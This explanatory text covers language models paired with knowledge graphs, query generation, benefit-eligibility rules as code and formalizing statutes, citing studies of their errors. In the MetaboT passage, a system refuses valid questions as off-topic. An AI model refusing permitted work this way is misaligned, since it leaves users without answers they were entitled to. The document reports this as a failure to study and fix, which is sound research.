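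A clinic's letter may say that a patient has "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Both are diseases, so the schema accepts either, and the verbatim search succeeds because "MS" appears in the letter. Only the rest of the letter can show which disease is meant, and language models are often good at using such context.

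Language models are much worse at producing the identifier from memory, as Bombieri and colleagues found when they asked for official codes. It is safer to have a program search the ontology for candidates and let the model choose among them. This prevents the model from returning a code that does not exist, though it can still choose the wrong candidate.

The same problem arises on a larger scale when two organisations merge their graphs and must decide which classes in one ontology correspond to which in the other. *OAEI-LLM-T* (Qiang, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) collects the errors that ten language models made at this task. It uses seven sets of ontologies from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, which publishes reference answers by experts. One set covers human and mouse anatomy, and another academic conferences. In one conference example, the class "Chair" should match "Chairman"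 in the other ontology. GPT-4o found this match, the smaller GPT-4o-mini found none, and Llama 3 8B chose "Conference Chair".

Qiang and colleagues distinguish between matches that a model leaves out, adds, or gets wrong. A wrong match can be too general ("ConferenceRole" for "Chair"), too specific ("SessionChair"), plainly false ("ConferenceFurniture") or open to dispute. In the anatomy set, most of the wrong matches were open to dispute or too specific, and very few were plainly false.

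A nearly right match can do more harm than an absurd one, because a reviewer is less likely to notice it. Suppose one hospital's ontology has the class "diabetes", with type 1 and type 2 below it, and a model declares it equivalent to "type 2 diabetes" in another hospital's ontology. Because equivalence works in both directions, the reasoner concludes that every patient with diabetes has type 2, including those with type 1. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, but many people with type 2 do not. The reasoner would detect a contradiction if somebody had added an axiom that nobody has both types.

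The models also differed in the kind of error they tended to make. On anatomy, the GPT, Claude and Qwen models more often left out a match that the experts had made, while the Gemma and GLM models more often added one that the experts had not. Qiang and colleagues suggest using models that tend to omit matches for biomedicine, and models that tend to add them where people can easily correct the results. All ten models date from 2024 and most are small, so newer ones may make fewer errors of both kinds.

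The benchmark counts any disagreement with the reference as a hallucination, but Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that the references contain mistakes. They also used GPT-4o, one of the ten models under test, to classify wrong matches as false, disputed, too general or too specific. The finding that few matches were plainly false therefore depends partly on how GPT-4o classified its own errors and those of the other models.

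### From a question to a query

A query is a pattern with blanks. In the clinic's database, a query for who takes an anticoagulant has two lines, "person – takes – drug" and "drug – is an – anticoagulant", where "person" and "drug" are blanks and "drug" must have the same value in both lines. The database finds every way to fill the blanks with stored triples and returns Ana, with warfarin as the drug. The two common query languages are SPARQL, for graphs made of triples, and Cypher, for graphs whose points and arrows can also carry values such as a date.

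In the usual design, a language model receives the question and the graph's schema and writes a query. A program checks it, the database runs it, and the same model often turns the result into a sentence. The database returns exactly the stored facts that match the query, so errors come from the query, the facts themselves or the final sentence.

In *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering*, Pusch and Conrad (2024) tested an early system of this type on part of PrimeKG, a public graph of diseases, drugs, genes and related subjects. They used the neighbourhood of multiple sclerosis, which has 7,413 entities and 55,736 triples, and wrote 50 questions about it. Some questions needed a single relation, such as which drugs a patient with multiple sclerosis should not take. Others needed up to three, such as which biological pathways interact with the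 exposures that can lead to the disease.

For the question about drugs, a typical model wrote a query with three mistakes. It looked for multiple sclerosis among the pathways instead of the diseases, it pointed the arrow from the disease to the drug, and it asked for everything stored about each drug instead of its name. Pusch and Conrad's checker corrects all three:

`MATCH (d:disease {name:"multiple sclerosis"})<-[:contraindication]-(dr:drug) RETURN dr.name`

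The round brackets contain the points and the square brackets contain the relation. The checker can repair the query because the graph records that multiple sclerosis is a disease and that this kind of relation starts at a drug.

With the checker, GPT-4 Turbo answered 47 of the 50 questions correctly, GPT-4o 40 and the open model Llama 3 70B 23. A prompt with examples and a warning that the questioner might be fired over a mistake raised Llama's score to 37. GPT-4o relied almost entirely on the checker because it nearly always requested all the data about a drug instead of just the name. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of its queries correctly unaided, but the checker could repair only 23% of those it got wrong, because a better model makes fewer of the errors of form that a program can easily fix.

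A score of 94% on only fifty questions is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The journal version, *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Biomedical Question Answering* (Pusch and Conrad, 2025), reports 90% for GPT-4 Turbo. It also reports that changes to the prompt made little statistically significant difference, except that examples helped Llama.

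Pusch and Conrad built their questions from paths they had already found in the graph, so every question had an answer there. The names in the questions also had to match the graph's names exactly. A doctor may ask something the graph can't answer or use a different name for something in it.

### Reading the graph step by step

Many systems of that time did not write queries. Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, searched three academic databases and selected nine papers from 103 results. In eight of the nine systems, the language model received triples from the graph in its prompt and wrote the answer itself. Several collected the triples by following relations from node to node. For example, to find out when Olaf Scholz's party was founded, such a system follows the relation "party" from Scholz to the SPD,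 then "founded" from the SPD to 1863.

In some of these systems, the model has to choose each relation before retrieving what it leads to, and a large graph like Wikidata may offer hundreds of relations. One wrong choice leads to triples that are true but irrelevant. A formal query avoids this because the database tries every path that fits the pattern.

Wagner and colleagues found relative improvements of between 4% and 320% over the same models without a graph. The system with the 320% improvement answered 99.1% of a set of two-step questions correctly, so its model alone must have answered about 24% correctly. The models were mostly GPT-3.5 and others of its generation, and a current model would probably start from a higher score. None of the graphs had axioms in a formal logic, so no reasoner could have derived new facts from them or exposed a contradiction. Wagner and colleagues recommend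 that developers use formal queries and reasoners and leave the model to handle the language.

### Valid queries with wrong answers

Three sets of results from 2026 show how much the programs around a language model matter, each comparing the same model with and without them. *FatPlants 2.0* describes LipidBot, which answers questions about plant genes and fats. *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex* describes a system that looks for new uses of existing drugs. *CypherGuard* (Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system on 2,348 questions about seven graphs on general subjects.

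| System | Language model | Correct with a basic set-up | Correct with the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipidBot | GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 95% |
| ChatDRex | Qwen3.6 27B | 42% | 76% |
| CypherGuard | A weaker model | 63.4% | 88.5% |

CypherGuard brought a comparable gain with a stronger model. The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the questions differ. The models in the LipidBot and ChatDRex rows are also small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers, and the largest commercial models may do better.

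How the queries failed matters more for safety than how many failed. In the basic set-up that LipidBot replaced, 69% of the queries were correct and about 7% did not run at all. The remaining 24% or so ran without an error message but returned a wrong result. A user who gets a table of the wrong genes this way has no warning that anything is wrong.

Chen and colleagues sorted the faults they found into 32 kinds, 28 of which leave a query that still runs. In one example, a model is asked how many countries have diplomatic relations with Germany. Because the relation is mutual, the model writes a query that ignores the direction of the arrows. The query is well formed and fits the schema, but the graph stores each relation as two arrows, one each way, so the database counts every country twice.

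Counts can also go wrong because Cypher returns one row for every way to match the whole pattern. If Ana has two allergies and three drugs, a query that connects patients with both will match her six times, and counting rows instead of distinct patients will report six patients. Another frequent error is using separate variables for something that should be shared. Asked which drugs share a side effect with warfarin, a model may use one variable for warfarin's side effect and another for the other drug's, so the query returns every drug with any side effect.

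CypherGuard reduces such faults in three stages. First, the model receives fourteen rules for writing queries, such as removing duplicates before counting. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote these rules after reading the failed queries for a set of training questions. Once the model has written a query, a program corrects anything that conflicts with the schema or with how the graph stores a relation. This step handles the arrows between Germany and its partners. Finally, the database runs the query, and the system tries to repair it if it returns an error or no results. This last stage doesn't catch queries that run but return the wrong rows.

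Other checks use the ontology. *Increasing the Accuracy of LLM QA Systems with Ontologies* (2024) describes a program that compares each query with the ontology's axioms and sends any conflict back to the model so it can repair the query. The same researchers had earlier found that GPT-4 answered 16.7% of a set of business questions correctly from an ordinary database and 54.2% from a knowledge graph of the same data. But this type of check can flag correct queries when the axioms are wrong. If the clinic's ontology still has Doctor as the domain of "prescribes" and makes nurses and doctors disjoint, the check will flag a correct query for nurses who prescribe.

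In *Accurate SPARQL generation via in-context learning and schema-based query construction*, Nagazumi, Moriya and colleagues (2026) build queries for biological databases from the schema to avoid what they call structural hallucinations. Such methods can ensure that a query fits the graph, but it is harder to check that the query matches the question, because the question exists only in ordinary language.

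*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked who wrote "graphclust". The model searched for a publication of that name, and the database returned nothing. The model then explained its query in ordinary language and judged it plausible because publications have authors. But the user had meant a software package. After a one-sentence correction, the system returned the right name, Tabea Rebafka.

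The model's own check could not have found this error, because the query's only fault was that it didn't match what the user wanted. Pusch and colleagues also tested how well models detect faults by planting them in some of 90 queries about films, such as a reversed arrow or an actor who "eats" a film. Those faults are visible in the query. Only someone who knows what the user meant can notice that the system has wrongly searched for a publication, and a plain explanation gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

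Developers can also write the queries in advance instead of letting the model write them. The system in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* uses prewritten query templates for topics such as doses, contraindications and side effects. It identifies the purpose of a question, selects the matching template and fills in the names. The templates make malformed queries unlikely, and pharmacists could review each one before any parent or doctor relies on it. The system can still select the wrong template or misidentify the medicine, and it cannot answer questions that nobody foresaw.

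Tool selection can also cause errors. *MetaboT* describes a system that answers questions about the chemical compounds in living things, and reports a manual review of its failures. The system had refused valid questions as off-topic and tried to look up chemicals with a tool for species. With the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, the most common faults were wrongly refused questions and incorrect queries. With GPT-4o, nearly all the failures were incorrect queries for the hardest questions.

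### When the graph has no answer

A query may return an empty table because the fact doesn't exist, because it is missing from the graph, because the graph uses a different name for the drug or disease, or because the query is wrong. The table is the same in each case, so a language model that responds with "No drugs are contraindicated" is making a medical claim that the result alone doesn't support. "The search found no contraindicated drugs in the graph" would be accurate in all four cases, but of little help to a doctor.

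Automatic repair can make this worse. When a query returns nothing, CypherGuard first reverses an arrow and keeps the change if the new query returns data. This often helps, because models frequently get directions wrong. But suppose a graph records that knee osteoarthritis is a kind of osteoarthritis and lists no kinds of knee osteoarthritis. If someone asks for those kinds, the correct query returns nothing, so CypherGuard reverses it and gets "osteoarthritis". The schema can't be used to detect the error, because the relation has a disease at both ends. Unless another check catches it, the user gets a wrong answer instead of a correct empty result. On the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, a repair improves the score if it succeeds more often than it fails, but in medicine a false answer may do far more harm than an empty result.

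Dolci and colleagues point out that most tests of these systems assume the graph contains everything needed for the answer. They give the example of a question about the uses of a microwave oven. A language model alone answers that the oven reheats food, cooks simple meals and charges electronic devices. A system restricted to the graph answers only that the oven reheats food, because the graph contains no other uses. The restriction removes the false claim about charging devices, but also the true one about cooking simple meals.

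Some systems let the model fill gaps from its training. This can recover the simple meals, but it can also bring back the electronic devices, so users need to see which claims come from the graph. The influenza system is stricter. Its prompt tells the model not to add medicines, doses or safety information from outside the graph, and to say when the graph's evidence is insufficient. The model may not follow these instructions, however, so for a dose, it is safer to have a program copy the stored value into the answer than to have the model rewrite it.

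Incomplete lists are harder to recognise than empty results. If the graph contains 19 of the 20 drugs that a patient with multiple sclerosis should avoid, a correct query returns 19 names and no sign that one is missing. *AutoSchema* (2026), which queries public scientific databases, is intended for research, not clinical decisions, and advises users to check its answers against the evidence it returns. This check can catch a drug that is wrongly on the list, but a missing drug comes with no evidence to check, so a pharmacist has to look for it in another source.

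## Food assistance and Medicaid: extracting and updating eligibility rules

In the United States, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income households money for food, and Medicaid pays for health care for people with low incomes. States run both programs within federal rules, so eligibility can differ from state to state. The rules fill long manuals, and California's SNAP manual has 1,395 pages. State agencies apply the rules with software, and someone has to change the code whenever the rules change. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report for the Digital Government Hub (Kennan, Singh and colleagues, 2025), quotes a state official who called this work "a scramble".

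Rules as Code means publishing laws or official rules in a form that computers can execute, so that every office and website can use the same version. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates the practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated its community gaming regulation into code and used that code to build a compliance tool. Most of these projects are still pilots, and they focus on rules with definite conditions, such as those for benefits and taxes.

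The translation takes a lot of skilled labour. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of every US state's unemployment insurance requirements that government attorneys took months to compile by hand. Kennan and colleagues at Georgetown University ran four experiments to see how much of this work a language model could do. They tested models from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the kinds of error they found still matter.

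### Chatbot answers and summaries

The experiments covered SNAP and Medicaid in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, as well as SNAP in Alaska and Medicaid in Oklahoma. In the first experiment, the researchers questioned the web versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Gemini (1.5 Flash), and GPT-4o through its API. Some questions were general, such as "Who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas?" Others described a case, such as an Alaskan with a gross income of $1,975 a month.

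Two reviewers, neither an expert in the states' policies, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on three measures. The three models averaged 4.1 to 4.3 for being current and specific to the state, 4.3 to 4.6 for relevance, and 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. Completeness fell to 2.0 when a question asked for all the eligibility criteria at once. An answer that was entirely wrong still scored 1, so an average of 4 does not mean that 80% of the content was right.

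In the second experiment, GPT-4o received the official manuals through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program splits the documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. The researchers used 19 prompts for each of twelve combinations of state and benefit, which gave 228 answers. Average accuracy ranged by state from 4.2 to 4.8 for SNAP and from 4.3 to 5.0 for Medicaid. Completeness was much lower, ranging from 1.7 to 3.2 for SNAP and from 2.3 to 3.0 for Medicaid.

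GPT-4o gave one of the worst answers when asked for Georgia's SNAP criteria. It listed being between 53 and 59 years old, living with someone under 18, and already receiving SNAP. It had probably presented a passage about work requirements for current recipients as the conditions for getting food assistance. A 40-year-old reader would see no point in applying.

### Rule extraction with and without the manuals

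In the third experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o for rules in a fixed format that other software could read. They first let it find the rules in the manuals by itself, but the output changed too much with the wording of the prompt. They then wrote a template by hand that listed each rule, so GPT-4o only had to fill in the values, such as the income limit for each family size. The researchers scored its SNAP values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas against values they had taken from the manuals.

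Without the manuals, GPT-4o got none of the income or asset limits right in any of the three states. It got all of the work requirements right, and all of the citizenship rules except in Texas, where it gave a wrong residency requirement. Results were mixed for standard deductions and for certification periods (how long an approval lasts before the household has to renew it).

Citizenship and work rules were largely federal, so texts about any state would repeat much the same rules, giving a model many chances to learn them. Income limits vary with household size, year and sometimes state. Training text contains many such limits, and a model can't work out the right one from the name "Georgia". Birthdays, which Kalai and colleagues used to explain hallucination, are hard for models for the same reason.

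Guarino describes a further difficulty with asset limits in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*. Federal rules set a limit of $3,000, or $4,500 if someone in the household is elderly or disabled, but states have a policy option to remove it for most applicants. In 2025, 37 states and Washington, DC, had done so. Nebraska, one of the 13 states that still had a limit, set it at $25,000. Many websites give only the federal figures, so a model that repeats them will be wrong about most states.

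Guarino asked 44 models in August and September 2025 whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP. GPT-3.5 answered that the savings might make the person ineligible. GPT-5 and several others answered that it depended on the state and correctly named the 13 states with limits. This is only one question, but it suggests that a current model would score above 0% on asset limits even without documents.

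In the Georgetown experiment, GPT-4o filled in the template much more accurately when it could draw on the manuals. It wrote search queries, a program retrieved matching passages, and GPT-4o took the values from them. All but a few values were then correct. The errors included the certification period in Georgia, deductions in Pennsylvania and the monthly allotment in Texas. The Georgia error arose because the document collection lacked the relevant passage, and GPT-4o filled in the blank anyway, as if the retrieved text had to contain the answer.

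Retrieving more text makes such gaps less likely, but Kennan and colleagues found that GPT-4o then overlooked details because more of the text was irrelevant. They suggest asking the model to give a reference for each rule. If the template also allowed "not found" as a value, a program could reject any other value that no sentence in the manual supports.

The researchers had already done some of the most difficult work by deciding which rules the template would include and what form each would take. A score of 100% means that GPT-4o filled in every blank correctly, even if the template left out an important exception. Benefit rules also depend on one another. The gross income limit, for example, can depend on whether anyone in the household is elderly or disabled. If a template has one income limit for a household of three, GPT-4o could copy it correctly and a program using it could still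 wrongly refuse a couple living with a disabled parent, because the template doesn't connect the limit with disability. Kennan and colleagues recommend testing for such errors with complicated cases, and possibly giving the model a knowledge graph of how the rules are connected.

### Three ways to generate the code

In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a working program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. They supplied an excerpt from the manual and checked that the excerpt contained everything necessary, so retrieval could not have caused any of the errors.

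With a short prompt, GPT-4o identified many of the relevant rules but connected them badly. The program it wrote checked whether 16- and 17-year-old applicants were at school but never collected that information, so it stopped with an error. A detailed prompt worked best, telling GPT-4o to list the inputs, define how they were related, handle missing answers and include test cases. The resulting program was more consistent, but its output was still only partly correct, and age limits and other thresholds were written directly into the logic, where they are hard to find and update.

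Errors accumulated in the third design, although the researchers had expected it to do better because it divided the task into stages. GPT-4o summarized the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the program's logic, and turned the outline into code. The summary included the requirement that people aged 51 to 59 register, but left out the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted every carer, regardless of whom they cared for. It also did not define "head of household" as an input, so the finished program did not run.

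The error that stopped the program was the least dangerous, as with faulty database queries. If a programmer had fixed only that error, the program would have run and given wrong answers to carers and to sick people in their fifties. The ranking of the three designs is less certain than the errors, because the researchers judged one program from each design by hand and had no test cases from policy experts.

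### Generating a program before asking questions

Even a correct program needs facts about the applicant, and most applicants don't know which facts matter. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can ask for those facts. It uses short official descriptions of 82 benefits available in New York City, from tax credits to subsidized air conditioners. The model under test asks one question at a time, and another language model answers as a member of an invented household. The tested model decides when it has enough information, then predicts which benefits the household can get.

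Models working directly from the descriptions often stopped asking questions before they had the necessary facts. They also asked only about the user, although a child or grandparent might have qualified instead.

The researchers' own system, ProADA, has GPT-4o write a small program for each benefit before the conversation starts. Each program first runs on an empty record of the household. When it needs a fact the record lacks, such as the number of children, it stops, and a language model turns the missing item into a question. The model converts the reply into one of the values the program accepts, and the program runs again. This continues until there is a result of "eligible" or "not eligible" for every benefit. The language model words the questions and interprets the replies, while ordinary code stores the answers and determines eligibility.

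| How GPT-4o worked | F1 | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Asked and decided directly | 38.1% | 27.2 |
| Wrote out its reasoning before each step | 35.7% | 15.8 |
| Followed generated programs (ProADA) | 55.6% | 16.5 |

Deciding by coin toss would have scored 36.3%, so GPT-4o did little better than chance without a program to follow. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.2% when it held the conversation using programs written by GPT-4o. An office could therefore use a powerful commercial model once to write the code and keep applicants' answers about income or HIV status on its own computers.

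ProADA was still far from reliable. On the benchmark's first set of households, chosen to test as many parts of the rules as possible, ProADA with GPT-4o missed 61% of the benefits for which people qualified. On a second set, designed to resemble the city's population, it missed a third of them, and people did not qualify for 44% of the benefits it reported. One of the researchers played the agent's part for 39 decisions from the first set and got 89.7% right, compared with ProADA's 63.3% on the whole set.

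A mistake in a generated program affected every later conversation about that benefit. If a user replied "I don't know", the system could not continue, because the program had no way to represent an unknown fact. But code can be read and tested before anyone uses it, and it applies the same conditions to every household. Toles and colleagues advise against letting such a system make the final decision.

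### Newer models and newer rules

By 2026, models were much better, but the rules had changed. A federal law of July 2025 expanded SNAP's work requirements and tied some of the states' costs to their payment error rates, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on realistic SNAP questions from across the country and grades each answer on about seven expert-approved criteria. On 12 October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of the criteria.

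In the original study, published in June 2026, twelve models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer immediately from memory. Web search raised the average to 32.7%, and letting the models ask follow-up questions without search raised it to 52.7%. With both, the average was 58.4%. Another language model graded the answers. It agreed with experts on about 81% of a sample of criteria and was too strict about twice as often as it was too lenient, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

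Citizenship rules, which GPT-4o could mostly state from memory in 2024, were now among the harder topics. The twelve models averaged 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status, even with search and follow-up questions. The benchmark has only six such questions, and answering them takes more than filling in a value in a template. But Vals AI also found that models did poorly on the recent changes to immigrants' eligibility, so even a rule shared by all the states can become hard for models when it changes. They did better on the new exceptions to the work requirements, perhaps because people had written more about them.

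Every model had difficulty with local procedures because states often don't publish them. In one sample conversation, a user asked how long unspent benefits remain on a card in Missouri. The model explained the two methods that federal rules allow, said it could not confirm which one Missouri used, and advised the user to plan for the stricter one. GPT-4o had responded much less safely when the Georgia passage was missing.

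The nonprofit Code for America (2026) is developing tools with Anthropic for SNAP caseworkers. Route Fifty reports that caseworkers get an explanation of the policy and still decide eligibility themselves. They are also more likely than applicants to notice a wrong answer.

### Outdated rules and hallucinated rules

A language model can get an eligibility rule wrong by repeating one that used to be true, such as the immigration rules from before July 2025, or by making one up, such as an income limit no state has ever used. An applicant can't tell these errors apart and may lose food assistance because of either, but an agency needs a different check for each.

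Searching the manual for the number will expose most invented limits, but not an outdated limit if the manual is old. To catch outdated limits, the system needs to store the dates between which each document and each rule applies. GPT-4o's answer about Georgia included such dates for the age range of 53 to 59, which applied from October 2023 to September 2024. A system that stored the range without the dates would keep applying it after it had expired.

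Dates can be hard to recover from official documents. California's Medicaid plan exists partly as scanned pages, and some revoked passages are crossed out in pen. Software that extracts the words but not the pen strokes would treat these passages as current. Always preferring the newest document can also cause errors, because an amendment usually replaces only part of a policy. In the second experiment, GPT-4o made some of its errors because it focused on recent policies and overlooked older ones that still applied.

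### Updating one income limit

Suppose a state raises its gross monthly income limit for a household of three from $2,700 to $2,800, starting on 1 October. Rosa has two children and earns $2,750 a month, so she is over the limit in September and within it in October.

A language model can read the state's notice and fill in a form with the new limit, the household size, the starting date and the sentence or table row that contains them. A program then checks that the number and the quoted words appear in the notice. This check misses a number that is in the notice but used wrongly, such as the limit for a household of four entered for a different household size, so a person has to compare the form with the table, which takes a minute.

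The next task is to find everything that uses the limit. The limit may appear in the eligibility rule, in a rule about when families must report higher earnings, on a public website and in refusal letters. If every rule is stored with a reference to the policy it comes from, an ordinary search finds all the rules that cite the changed paragraph. A language model can help find copies of the number in old code that has no such references, but it may miss some.

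*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) uses references of this kind to check official letters. A language model encodes California's SNAP rules, and an SMT solver tests whether the reasons given in the letters are compatible with them. When a reason conflicts with the rules, the solver identifies the smallest set of incompatible statements and the legal provision involved. The solver could flag an October letter that refused Rosa because of the $2,700 limit, if somebody had already updated the encoded rule. A conflict means that the letter's reasoning is wrong, though the refusal might still be right for another reason.

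A model can also propose the edit, which should add the new limit with its starting date and keep the old one, because the office may still have to decide appeals about September. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a similar task, updating US tax calculations from 2020 to 2021. Each model made ten attempts, which the researchers ranked. When only the tax brackets changed, GPT-4's top four versions were correct on all 100 test cases. Three of GPT-3.5's top four were also correct on all 100 when it edited the 2020 code, but all four failed every case when it wrote the code from scratch.

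Deductions were harder for GPT-4, whose four top-ranked versions each got only 51 of the 100 cases right, even with the old code to edit. Yet on every input these versions gave the most common answer among the ten attempts, so an office that trusted the majority would have accepted a program that was wrong about half the time. The researchers later found that even small models could accurately insert new values into existing code, which is all Rosa's case requires.

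Before anyone accepts the edit, a program should list every line that differs between the old and new versions. This shows whether the model has also changed an unrelated deduction. If the rules are available as logical conditions, an SMT solver can also check whom the edit affects. The engineer has it search for any household whose result has changed, other than households of three with incomes above $2,700 and up to $2,800 from October onwards. If the solver returns "unsat", the edit affects nobody else. If the model has also changed the limit for households of four, the solver returns one of those households as a counterexample.

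The office then reruns its saved cases, a procedure that programmers call regression testing. For a household of three, they might include these:

| Month | Gross income | Result before the edit | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $2,750 | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| October | $2,700 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| October | $2,750 | Over the limit | Within the limit |
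| October | $2,800 | Over the limit | Within the limit |
| October | $2,801 | Over the limit | Over the limit |

The September case fails if the model has overwritten the old limit instead of adding a new one. The case at $2,800 fails if the model has written "less than" where the policy has "at most". These tests have to be deterministic, meaning the same code and case always produce the same result. If a language model judged the cases, a changed result could come from that model rather than from the edit.

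The tests also need correct expected results. A language model can suggest cases, especially near the limits, but if it misread the notice, it may repeat the mistake in the expected results, and the faulty code will pass. PolicyEngine, an open model of US taxes and benefits, uses separate AI agents to write rules, create tests, check references and review the work. This separation helps, but two agents can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so a policy specialist should confirm the expected results.

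When nobody knows the exact answer to a complicated case, a tester can compare a program's results for two similar people. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues use the rule that a blind taxpayer must never do worse than an otherwise identical taxpayer who can see. Their earlier tests of this kind found that an open-source tax program had left out some eligibility conditions, including one that barred married people who filed separately from claiming the earned income tax credit, a credit for people with low earnings. A test for the new SNAP limit could check that a household that passes the income test would also pass with $100 less income.

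An official then compares the notice, the edited lines and the changed cases side by side before approving the change. The official may have to settle questions that the notice leaves open. For example, if Rosa applied on 28 September and the office decides her case on 3 October, the notice may not specify which limit applies. A model could offer a plausible answer and a programmer could code it, but only the agency that made the rule has the authority to decide.

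## Traffic, tax and telecoms law: turning statutes into logic

Rosa's income limit was a number in a table, so an official could check the program's copy against the notice in a minute. Many statutes give no number, and whoever formalizes them (translates them into logic or code) also has to decide what the words mean. A formalization is faithful if it means the same as its source. As with database queries, software can check a formula's form much more easily than its faithfulness.

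Formalizing law by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report that an experienced coder formalizes four or five pages a day. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages, according to Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*. At that rate, one coder would need three to four years to formalize it, and parliament would keep amending it during that time.

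### Why statutes are hard to formalize

Statutes often state a general rule and then make exceptions to it. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) found "unless" clauses in 23% of the sections of Virginia driving law it reviewed and "except" clauses in 30%. When an exception applies, a reasoner given both the rule and the exception may derive the conclusions of both, unless someone has specified which one prevails.

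Cross-references cause a different problem. An Australian telecoms code allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. To encode that rule, a coder has to formalize the other three clauses too and use the same names in all four.

Legislators also leave some words undefined, sometimes on purpose. Texas law requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical", and the state's highest criminal court used dictionaries to interpret "nearly" and "practical". The court read the phrase as protecting drivers who can't always stay entirely within a lane. A limit in centimetres would be easier to compute with, but it would remove that protection.

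### One traffic rule, two formalizations

The Texas rule has two clauses. A driver on a road with marked lanes "shall drive as nearly as practical entirely within a single lane". Under the second clause, the driver "may not move from the lane unless that movement can be made safely". Three yes-or-no facts are enough for a simplified translation:

- Out: part of the vehicle is outside its lane.
- Practical: the driver could practically have kept it inside.
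- Safe: the movement is safe.

The first clause forbids Out when Practical is true. The second has an exception, and "may not … unless" forbids Out whenever Safe is false. If a driver has to obey both clauses, breaking either one is a violation:

Violation = (Out and Practical) or (Out and not Safe)

This formula follows the text closely, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected it in November 2022. One night in 2017, a police officer was following a rented truck driven by Sheila Jo Hardin. After a curve, the truck's right rear tyre crossed the lane line for a few seconds, with no other vehicles nearby. The officer stopped her for leaving her lane, and a search led to charges of forgery and fraudulent possession of identifying information. If she had broken no traffic law, the officer had no ground for the stop and the prosecution could not use the evidence.

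Judge Newell (2022), in *Hardin, Sheila Jo*, wrote for six of the nine judges that the two clauses describe a single offence. A driver commits it only by leaving the lane unsafely:

Violation = Out and not Safe

Judge Keller (2022), in *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin*, wrote for the other three that the clauses impose separate duties, which gives the first formula. The two formulas agree whenever the vehicle is inside its lane. When it is outside, they compare as follows:

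| Practical to stay inside? | Safe? | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No violation | Violation |
| Yes | No | Violation | Violation |
| No | Yes | No violation | No violation |
| No | No | Violation | Violation |

An SMT solver searching for a situation where the formulas differ could return only the first row, which is Hardin's case. Nothing made her movement unsafe, and Keller pointed out that she could have stayed in her lane around the curve.

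Newell argued that a separate duty under the first clause would leave the safety clause with no effect, and that "as nearly as practical" is too vague to define a crime on its own. Keller replied that the majority's reading makes the first clause unnecessary. The majority's formula omits Practical, so a driver may straddle two lanes for ten minutes if that is safe. The prosecution had also warned that lane markings would become mere suggestions, according to the State Prosecuting Attorney's *Hardin, Sheila Jo* (2019).

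The judges even disagreed about the word "and" between the clauses. Keller explained that it has opposite effects in two kinds of statute. Aggravated robbery requires robbery and serious injury, so one without the other is not aggravated robbery. But if a statute requires a driver to give a name and help the injured after an accident, a driver who neglects either duty breaks the law. A language model that always translates "and" the same way will get one kind of statute wrong.

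A Texas appeals-court opinion traces the dispute to 1998, when a court in Austin required proof that the movement was unsafe. In 2016, four judges of the state's highest criminal court took the opposite view. In 2017, a programmer could have defended coding the rule either way. The 2022 decision settled the dispute without changing the statute, so an office that updated its code only after amendments would have missed it.

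### The Highway Code in Logical English

In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B translate junction rules from the UK Highway Code for use in self-driving cars. The output was in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program converts into executable rules. Every sentence must fit a template such as `*an agent* must *an action* at *a location*`, where the asterisks mark the parts that vary. People without training in logic can read the result.

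Under Rule 175, a driver must stop behind the white line unless the light is green. On amber, a driver may continue only after crossing the line, or when too close to it to stop without risking a collision. Slightly shortened, the model's translation had two rules, in which "ego" is the car that is making the decision:

1. ego must stop behind the line if the light is not green.
2. ego can go on if the light is amber and ego has already crossed the line or is too close to stop.

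Suppose the light turns amber just after a car has crossed the line. Amber is not green, so the first rule requires the car to stop behind a line it has already passed. The second rule, which is the exception, allows it to go on. The translation does not give the exception priority, although every reader of the original understands that it has it.

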